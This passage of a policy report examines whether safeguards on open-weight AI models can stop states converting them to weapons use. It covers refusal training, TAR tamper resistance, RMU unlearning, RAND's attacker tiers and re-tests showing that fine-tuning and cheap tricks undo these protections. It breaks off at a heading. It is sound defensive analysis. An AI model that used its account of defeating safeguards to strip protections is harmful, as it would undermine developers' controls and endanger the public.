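# Making released AI models costly to convert to weapons use, as support for an international agreement

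## Released models, conversion, and who would do the converting

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Most well-known open-weight models are general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for systems that perform a wide variety of tasks and that people often adapt to particular fields. Some of those fields are military. If governments agreed to restrict the use of AI in weapons design, for example, any of them could still adapt a published model in private. Conversion means adapting a released model to a use that an agreement restricts. Researchers have proposed several safeguards that a developer would build into the model or the hardware to prevent or slow conversion. How useful these safeguards are to an agreement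 depends on whether they work against a government that wants to get past them.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model breaks text into word fragments called tokens, then calculates a probability for each possible next token by multiplying and adding with billions of stored numbers called weights. Everything the model can do, from French grammar to organic chemistry, depends on the weights, and engineers can only partly trace which weights do what.

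The weights begin as random values. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the computer works through a huge amount of text, compares the model's guess for each next token with the real one, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. RAND, a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this took thousands of GPU-years for OpenAI's GPT-4 (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). It also cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023. Using a finished model costs far less, by RAND's estimate under half a cent per thousand tokens.

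Fine-tuning nudges the weights in the same way, but it starts from finished weights and uses a much smaller, specialised set of texts. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, pointed out that published weights let people add abilities to a model without paying for pretraining, and that researchers kept making the process cheaper. One method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers beside them. On a model with 175 billion weights, it cut how many numbers had to be trained about ten-thousandfold, and the result appeared to perform as well as full fine-tuning. Other researchers combined this method with lower-precision storage of the weights, which cut the memory needed to a fifteenth.

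Those were the economics three years ago, and the later stages of training have since become more important. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks. Outsiders who have the weights can apply these techniques themselves.

### Why nobody can take a model back

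The strongest commercial models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in requests. The company can watch for misuse, block certain requests, ban customers, fix a weakness the day someone finds it, and withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), observes that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. A model with a trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a single commercial drive. People copy it, pass it on and run it where nobody is monitoring its use. RAND concludes that guarding particular copies of a public model no longer has any value.

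The only safeguards that stay with a released model file are those the developer trained into it, usually a habit of refusing harmful requests. The French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in the autumn of 2026. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the company claimed that the model refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three standard tests, the best figure for any open model. The same announcement warned that the protections on Mistral's own service do not come with the weights. The refusal rate applies to the model as Mistral released it and does not show how the model would behave after someone retrained it.

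Retraining of that sort is common. Tampering is any change to a released model's weights or internal workings made to remove a safeguard, and AISI considers refusal training often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term for models with their refusals removed. So a person who wants a model without refusals seldom has to tamper with one, because somebody more skilled has usually done it already and posted the result.

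Licence terms do not reliably prevent military use of released models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions the allegation that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it, and treats this as a sign of how little such terms can enforce. Even if true, the allegation concerns a contract between a company and its users, so it cannot show how states would treat a promise to one another. It does illustrate how hard it is to enforce a prohibition on someone who already has the model weights.

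The developer also cannot update a safeguard in a published file. A safeguard published in 2026 therefore has to withstand every method that anyone works out by 2030, whereas a closed model's defences only need to stop current methods because the developer can keep updating them.

### One model, two conversions

Suppose a company publishes a model that schools, clinics and small firms use to explain textbook chemistry, summarise reports, write software and plan delivery routes. A weapons laboratory downloads it and fine-tunes it on an archive of its own test reports, producing an assistant that helps its scientists find past experiments relevant to a current failure and answers technical questions the published version would decline. A general staff fine-tunes the same model on past operation orders, supply tables and war-game records, producing a tool that drafts plans for moving brigades.

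These two conversions pose different problems for safeguard designers. The weapons laboratory wants knowledge from a narrow field, and a developer can at least try to keep that field out of the model or train the model to refuse questions about it. The general staff wants almost entirely the same abilities as a delivery firm, such as reading maps, matching lorries to loads and noticing that two instructions conflict. No developer could remove those abilities and still have a product. Refusals and the removal of weapons knowledge may therefore hinder the laboratory's assistant, but they would have little effect on the planning tool. A lock that ties the weights to approved chips could hinder both, since it works regardless of what the user wants the model for.

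Chan and colleagues, who used chemical attacks by small groups as their example, argued that fine-tuning helps an attacker only if suitable texts exist to fine-tune on. They also conceded that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for such an attack. That concession is now dated. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The condition about data still applies, but a government with a weapons programme can meet it more easily than a small group can, because it already has the texts.

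Both conversions would leave little for the other parties to an agreement to observe. Inspectors under older arms-control treaties could count launchers or seal a reactor. With a released model, students and weapons scientists use the same file, so banning the file would also ban civilian use. The prohibited act is additional training, which can run on computers that do other work the rest of the week, and the parameters it adds may take up a tiny fraction of the space of the original model. A government that converts a model in secret does not submit it for testing, and Chan and colleagues worried that inspectors could not keep up even with people who adapt models openly and for good reasons, since testing one model for dangerous abilities can take expert staff a long time.

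### Four kinds of converter

*Individuals and small groups* have the fewest resources, with little money, few specialists and no classified archive. The largest open-weight models need specialised machines, but smaller models catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute that measures AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. A safeguard that takes a few weeks of expert work to defeat might stop most people in this group, as long as nobody who has defeated it publishes the result.

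*States that cannot train a comparable model* may be the ones for whom a safeguard matters most. Such a state may have a competent weapons laboratory, an intelligence service and all the secret documents it needs, and lack only the computers and engineers for a large pretraining run. A published model would let it skip that run. Many states are in this position. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of significant models from 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom.

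*States that can train a comparable model* have less need of a released one. A safeguard on a released model could at most delay them, by making them use a model from their own industry instead. Whether the delay would be long enough to matter depends on how advanced their own developers are and how willing those developers are to help.

The remaining case is *the state whose own developer released the model*. A developer normally adds safeguards near the end of its work, to a copy of the trained weights, and publishes that copy. The unprotected version stays on the company's machines, and the government in whose territory those machines stand can ask for it, buy it or compel the company to hand it over. Safeguards in the published file don't hinder this government, because it never has to use that file. A hardware lock doesn't either, since whoever applied the lock had the weights before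 it. Filtering weapons-related text out of the training data is a partial exception. If the developer filtered from the start, no unfiltered version exists until somebody trains one. But the developer knows what it removed and may still have the text, which it could use for fine-tuning later.

RAND's analysis is about theft of model weights, and most of it assumes that the thief is a foreign government. RAND adds that companies will find weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. A government can get the weights even more easily by lawful order or from a willing company.

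If a country's companies publish protected models and its government can get the unprotected originals, the safeguards restrain every party except that government. Negotiators would notice this imbalance. A promise to delete the originals would be hard to check from abroad, since copying a file can leave no trace for an inspector to find.

### What "state-level" means

The phrase "state-level adversary" can be vague. RAND's 2024 report defines five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, that can make it more precise by describing an attack in terms of the people, time and money behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints and uses these definitions.

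| Category | People and time | Budget for the one operation | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional knowledge of information security, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
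| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A state-level adversary, then, is one that can mount an OC4 operation, and for a weapons programme that a major power ranks among its highest priorities, the right comparison is OC5. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. A safeguard that stops ten professionals working for several months but fails against a hundred people working for a year would therefore fail against the kind of operation these governments run routinely.

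The categories rank operations without measuring whether a country can train a large model. This is useful because a country can have one ability without the other. Many intelligence agencies reach OC4. Its $10 million budget would not have covered the reported cost of GPT-4's pretraining, while OC5's $1 billion would have covered it a dozen times. Some governments with budgets between those two sums can afford to attack a safeguard but not to train their own model, so they need the published one.

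RAND designed the scale for break-ins, and some of it fits conversion badly because getting a published file doesn't require one. A thief inside a company's network may get one chance before being detected, whereas people working on a downloaded model can fail repeatedly in private and start again from a fresh copy. The scale also leaves out the weapons scientists and classified documents that a government would bring to the job. For these reasons, an OC4 budget probably understates what a state could do to a safeguard. RAND's interviewees also agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the weaker categories, so the scale is least certain for the attackers that matter most here.

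RAND also notes that putting a price on an attack is misleading when the attacker is a state, because states develop a capability once, maintain it and use it many times. Each later operation therefore costs them far less than the first. If the same holds for tampering, a government laboratory that has learned to defeat one kind of safeguard will pay much less to defeat it in the next model that uses it.

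### How good the published models are

Converting released models is worthwhile only if they are good. At the end of 2026, released models are a few months behind the best. The newest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all came out in November, and nobody can download them, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In September, Hedlin named four leading open-weight models, all Chinese: GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Mistral has since claimed that its Large 4 beat the first three in blind coding tests.

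In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate the previous October was around three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, it listed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo as 177.

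Estimates of the lag between open and closed models are longer for hacking ability. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models AISI tested in 2025. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so their estimates do not prove that the gap is widening, but they do not support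 the idea that it is closing fast either.

None of these figures measures weapons science or military planning, and AISI says its cyber results allow no inference to other abilities, so the lag in the fields that an agreement would restrict is unknown. The figures do show that a government without a large developer of its own can get, for free, roughly what the best laboratories had in the spring or summer, and can choose among several publishers in at least three countries. A safeguard on one of those models achieves little if the government can download another of similar ability that lacks the safeguard.

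### Four measures

Developers and researchers have four main ways to raise the cost of conversion. Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a safeguard working after others retrain the model. Developers can also remove weapons knowledge, either by unlearning, which alters a finished model until it no longer shows that knowledge, or by data filtering, which keeps the relevant text out of the training data. A non-fine-tunable model is one on which fine-tuning for a restricted task fails or runs very slowly. A hardware lock lets the weights run properly only on authorised chips.

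Buyers of the civilian product can judge some of this for themselves, but they can seldom judge the filtering. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with a full account of its training data. For what buyers can't judge, the evidence consists mostly of tests in which researchers attack a safeguard with a stated attack budget, meaning the data, training steps, computation and skill that they allow the attacker. A test with a hobbyist's budget supports claims only about hobbyists. Each of the four measures therefore has to be judged by how large a budget different attackers would need to defeat it.

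## Training a model so that its safeguards survive retraining

Tamper-resistant training is an attempt to fix a known weakness in refusal training, the safeguard that most released models carry. Developers add refusals after pretraining, by training the model on sample conversations and people's ratings of competing answers. This changes how the model responds but leaves in place most of what it learned in pretraining, including hazardous chemistry. Fine-tuning the refusals away makes that knowledge available again.

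### What the early studies found

Researchers usually measure an attack on a safeguard in training steps. In each step, the computer reads a batch of texts, often 32 or 64, and adjusts the model's weights once. Starting in 2023, several groups reported that a few steps were enough to remove refusals. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) review this work in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and call the removal trivial. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, and one group used such a service to remove the protections of GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never published. Another group found that refusals could weaken even when users fine-tuned a model for innocent purposes.

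Ordinary methods have not improved much since. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and concluded that attackers could consistently undo the best refusal training and unlearning within dozens of training steps. They also concluded that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

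### How TAR works

The best-known attempt to make safeguards survive retraining is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It borrows from adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly attacks a model during training and corrects it after each attack. TAR uses retraining as the attack.

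TAR also borrows from meta-learning, a set of techniques for finding starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. In TAR, the developer instead looks for starting weights from which fine-tuning on weapons-related text goes badly, while the model still works normally for other users.

The procedure begins with a finished model and an ordinary safeguard. For weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained the model until its internal activity on hazardous text resembled random noise. Then they repeated the following cycle 750 times:

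1. *Inner loop.* Starting from the current weights, the developer runs a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps, mostly on hazardous text.
2. *Check.* At intervals along the way, the developer measures how far the safeguard has worn off, using hazardous text that the simulated attack did not use.
3. *Outer loop.* The developer goes back to the weights as they stood before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would do less damage. The same adjustment also takes account of a second measurement, of ordinary ability.

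The third step uses an approximation, because calculating exactly how a small change to billions of starting weights would carry through 64 further training steps takes too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They calculate the correction that the attacked weights need and apply it to the starting weights.

In mathematical form, the developer looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

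$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}})\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights before any attack.
- $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after one of them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set.
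- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, a number that is low when the safeguard still holds after the attack. $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the hazardous text used to measure it.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is the retain loss, which is low when the unattacked model still handles ordinary text well. $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is that ordinary text.
- $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}$ are multipliers with which the developer decides how much each half counts.

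The retain loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is a piece of ordinary text and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction error. The term $h_{\theta}(x)$ is the model's internal activity while it processes $x$, and $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the same activity before the 750 cycles began. The squared distance between them grows if the model starts to process ordinary text differently.

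Most of the difficulty lay in choosing the tamper-resistance loss. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty than by making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, which is the obvious choice. When they maximized the error, it rose sharply during the first steps of a simulated attack but soon fell again, so the attacker lost very little time. The uncertainty loss is low when the attacked model spreads its probabilities evenly over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, and by the end of training the model did this through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a different loss, which is low if the attacked model still ranks a refusal above a harmful answer.

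### What its makers measured

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They made separate versions for biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and refusals. For the first three, they measured knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons work, on which guessing scores 25%. The test attacks ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones, and used 64 texts a step, or 32,000 in total. The team ran 26 variants of the attack in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two fields, repeating each variant three times.

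| Field | Restricted test, original model | Restricted test, TAR before attack | Restricted test, TAR after attacks (average) | General knowledge, original model | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The biosecurity row is the most informative because the original model had enough knowledge in that field for an attack to recover. Models protected by four competing methods scored between 61% and 66% after the same attacks, so those methods had barely slowed the attacker. In the other two fields the original model scored under 50%, so even a complete failure of the safeguards would have looked modest.

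General knowledge fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. Tamirisa and colleagues could reduce the loss by lowering the multiplier on tamper resistance. In biosecurity, cutting it from 4 to 1 raised general knowledge to 62.5% but let the average attack reach 39.9%. A company would find either loss hard to accept, because its customers can compare models before choosing and a rival's model without the safeguard would be better.

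The refusal version did much worse. After ten passes of retraining on 541 sample conversations, the ordinary model complied with 72.5% of prompts designed to get round its refusals, and the TAR version complied with 63.9%. Before any tampering, the TAR version had complied with 31.4% of these prompts and the ordinary model with 14.7%. The TAR version's score for conversation dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

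Legitimate customers could still adapt a TAR model, within limits. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity version on economics texts and raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the restricted test rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when the fine-tuning data included hazardous text, the model's general ability suffered as well. They accept that an honest user would have to keep such text out of the data, which could be difficult for a vaccine company.

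Tamirisa and colleagues have had to narrow their claims about TAR. According to Qi and colleagues, the original claim was that it resisted 28 attack variants for up to 5,000 retraining steps. After publication, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that hazardous material had got into their set of ordinary text, and that a fault in widely used software had made the test attacks present texts in the same orders as the simulated attacks used in training. With both problems corrected, TAR held consistently for 500 steps, and between 500 and 1,000 the outcome varied from run to run.

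### When others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, repeated the developers' tests of the published TAR model for biosecurity with small changes. They did the same for RepNoise, another group's method, which trains a model until its internal representations of harmful material look like noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model with 7 billion weights still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.

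Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the order of the fine-tuning texts. They ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks of 1,000 steps. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy on the biosecurity test. Those figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so they had not been misreported. But in five tries, each attack exceeded 60% at least once, close to the original model's score.

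The attacks also succeeded more reliably with a standard public training program in place of the one TAR's makers had written. A small adjustment to the training settings turned an attack that sometimes failed into one that consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. An earlier release of the TAR model regained accuracy without any tampering. It scored at chance when the questions came in the test's standard format, but above 45% when they came in the model's usual chat format and a person or another model read the answers. The later release does not have this weakness, but it has become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

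Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on text unrelated to weapons, and its score on the biosecurity test largely recovered. Such text cannot teach biosecurity, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. RepNoise's protection largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR's protection came from a disturbance at the start of fine-tuning that could derail the whole run. If they are right, TAR makes that stage of retraining unreliable but otherwise leaves the model much the same for an attacker who gets past it.

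These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, and TAR's corrected claim is firm only up to 500 steps, so the results are compatible. The difference matters little for a treaty, however, because doubling the length of such a run costs an attacker almost nothing.

The way researchers report such tests can also mislead. TAR's headline figure averages over all the attack variants, but an attacker needs only one variant to work. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 variants were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same collection of texts, with different settings. Qi and colleagues compare such claims with the ratings of residential safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and buyers know that the rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. TAR's corrected claim would similarly be a rating for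 500 steps of fine-tuning of roughly the kinds that its makers simulated.

### Testing many models in the same way

The re-tests of TAR and RepNoise leave open whether other methods would do better. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of unlearning and safety training methods against both attacks that work through prompts and attacks that alter the model. Robert Kirk, a co-author, summarised the result for AISI as showing that current methods of removing harmful behaviour are easily undone. Che and colleagues argued that evaluators should therefore routinely tamper with models, because testing with prompts alone underestimates what someone with the weights could get a model to do.

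A later and larger comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, about 7,500 runs in all. A run counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general exam, because an attacker has no use for a model that answers everything badly. The study rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, and the worst attack on each model scored above 0.74.

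Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had protected and published. Only TAR did noticeably better in the worst case, lowering the score from 0.88 to 0.76. But it scored 0.18 on the general exam before any attack, against about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven protective methods and applied each to three models. TAR reduced the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two of the other methods, CTRL and T-Vaccine, severely damaged the general ability of the Llama models, whose exam scores fell from around 0.4 to below 0.1. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still 0.70 or more with these two methods.

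The most useful result for judging claims about protection came from a deliberately weakened attack, which allowed at most 64 steps and used fine-tuning data that was only 2% harmful. Some of the defences had originally targeted attackers of about this strength. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a method called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. In a paper that reported only this result, the problem would look solved. Against the full-strength attack, however, every version of every defence in the same experiment ended at 0.82 or higher.

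Larger models were not more resistant either. In preliminary runs on unprotected models with 32 and 70 billion weights, 64 harmful examples were enough for scores of 0.86 and 0.93, slightly above those of the smaller models from the same families. *TamperBench*'s experiments concern refusals, so they do not measure how well a method that removes knowledge would hold up, a limit that matters for weapons work.

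### Simulated attackers and real ones

These failures all happen because a developer can train only against attacks that somebody has thought to simulate, while the attacker chooses an attack afterwards and has the protected weights and usually the published method. For each weapons field, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attacks, which all ran for 64 steps and differed only in the texts, their order and the size of each adjustment. The 26 test attacks in biosecurity varied more, and TAR was least dependable against those least like the simulated six. A common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, which the simulation had left out, largely defeated its protection.

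The mismatch is visible in the objective. TAR lowers the average of the tamper-resistance loss over $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$. Anyone relying on the safeguard needs to know the worst case over every attack that a given budget $B$ can pay for:

$$\max_{\mathrm{attack}\in\mathcal{A}_{B}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}})$$

The set $\mathcal{A}_{B}$ is far larger than $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$, and nobody can list its members, so a low average over six of them does not bound the maximum over the whole set. Some of its members also don't involve retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports in its abstract that cheap changes without retraining raised the rate at which safeguarded models, including TAR's, complied with harmful requests from below 10% to between 16%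 and 96%.

Defenders can respond by simulating a wider range of attacks during training. Tamirisa and colleagues did this once, after an attack that combined two kinds of text broke an early version of TAR, with an average accuracy of 58.7% on the biosecurity test. They added a 64-step version of that attack to the simulated ones, and the average fell to 29.7%, even though the test attack ran for 500 steps. The average over all 26 attacks also improved, from 44.9% to 35.2%. They also found that longer simulated attacks produced longer-lasting protection, so a developer with more computing power could make the protection last longer.

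Some evidence suggests that this approach could go further. Che and colleagues found that a few underlying factors account for how well models resist many different attacks, and that the success of some kinds of tampering correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks. If attacks are that similar, a developer might cover most of them by simulating a few well-chosen ones. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a more varied set of attacks, perhaps starting during pretraining. They add that methods applied after pretraining may be fundamentally limited in how deeply they can remove knowledge.

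The reply has two weaknesses as support for an agreement. First, patching works only before release, and Tamirisa and colleagues could repair their early version because they found the hole in time. Second, protecting a model with 8 billion weights took eight high-end GPUs, and the leading open-weight models are many times that size. Tamirisa and colleagues list extending the method to larger models as an unsolved computational problem.

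### How these budgets compare with a state's

Researchers measure attack budgets in steps, tokens, computation or effort, with no agreed way to convert between them, so any comparison with a government's budget has to be rough. The longest attacks in the re-tests by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, and TAR's original claim, since abandoned, covered only up to 5,000. Casper and colleagues put the best protection yet achieved in tests by outsiders at several hundred steps. They estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

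Suppose one attack run costs 50 dollars. An operation at OC4, the RAND category for leading state-sponsored groups, has up to 10 million dollars, enough for 200,000 such runs. Runs would cost more on the models that a weapons programme would want. If the cost rises in proportion to size, a run on a model with a trillion weights would cost 125 times as much, or 6,250 dollars, and the same budget would still cover 1,600 runs. Qi and colleagues needed at most five runs to get a successful attack in each of the settings that TAR's developers had reported as failures or partial failures. Hossain and colleagues carried out their 7,500 runs on small models, using a computing cluster provided by a research charity. An OC4 operation also has a hundred specialists for a year, who would spend much of that time working out why a given safeguard resists attack, as Qi and colleagues did for TAR.

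Tamirisa and colleagues do not claim that TAR can stop such an opponent. They assume an attacker who will not spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, reasoning that anyone with that much computing power could train a model without safeguards. The whole OC4 budget is about an eighth of the reported cost of pretraining GPT-4, which may or may not be a "significant fraction". An OC5 budget is well outside the assumption. They also say that attackers can eventually get round tamper resistance, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

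Difficulty finding suitable training text might still hold some attackers back, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this could be a real obstacle. It would hardly stop a government weapons laboratory, whose archive is more relevant than the public material researchers mostly use in their tests. The laboratory's attacks would therefore probably recover more of the suppressed capability than the researchers' attacks did.

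TAR therefore appears to offer only a short delay against a state that cannot train a comparable model. Nothing in the published tests suggests that the delay would last longer than days or weeks. A government whose own company had released the model would face no delay, because TAR is applied to a finished model and the government could use the version without the protection.

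## Erasing weapons knowledge from a trained model

TAR protects a safeguard already in a model. For weapons knowledge, that safeguard is usually unlearning, which in principle goes further than refusal training. If the knowledge is gone, removing the model's refusals will not give a government access to it. Researchers have mostly used one set of exam questions to check whether the knowledge is gone.

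### The WMDP questions

The TAR scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), together with an unlearning method. Its 3,668 questions cover biosecurity (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemical security (408).

A public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself be a hazard, so the WMDP benchmark asks about closely related knowledge, such as the steps that come before the dangerous ones and the general background a weapons-maker would also need. Specialists wrote the questions and then screened them for sensitive and export-controlled material. Li and colleagues assume that a model that has lost this related knowledge has probably lost the dangerous knowledge too, which is plausible but hard to check in public.

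The test is a proxy in other ways as well. Choosing one answer out of four is much easier than helping a laboratory work out why an experiment failed. WMDP does not cover nuclear weapons, missiles or military planning. A low score is decent evidence that a model would be a poor tutor for a beginner in the fields the test covers, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's value to professionals, who already know the textbook answers.

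### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) with the test. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the list to the next layer. RMU interferes with these numbers at one layer partway through the model.

The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set holds the material to erase, for which Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages about hacking. The retain set holds ordinary text, for which they used Wikipedia articles. Training then makes the following sum as small as possible:

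$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{forget}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_{\theta}(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_{\theta}(t)-h_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

- $h_{\theta}(t)$ is the activity at the chosen layer when the model reads token $t$, and $h_{\theta_0}(t)$ is the activity of the original model at the same point.
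- $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$.
- $u$ is a random direction, drawn once at the start, and $c$ is a number that sets how far along it the activity should go.
- $\alpha$ decides how much the retain set counts.

RMU's forget loss pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless point. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any in pretraining and produce wrong answers. The retain loss keeps the activations on all other text where they were. RMU adjusts the weights of only three neighbouring layers, so it takes far less compute than TAR, which simulates 750 attacks.

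On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, RMU cut the biosecurity score from about 64% to 31% and the cybersecurity score from 44% to 28%. The score on a general-knowledge exam fell by only one point, to 57%, whereas TAR lowered its model's score by more than ten. RMU reduced scores on the exam's virology and computer security sections noticeably more than on general biology.

Li and colleagues mainly had closed models in mind. If a customer uses a company's fine-tuning service to restore hazardous knowledge, the company can repeat the unlearning before it gives the customer access to the fine-tuned model. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can enforce this step.

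### What relearning brings back

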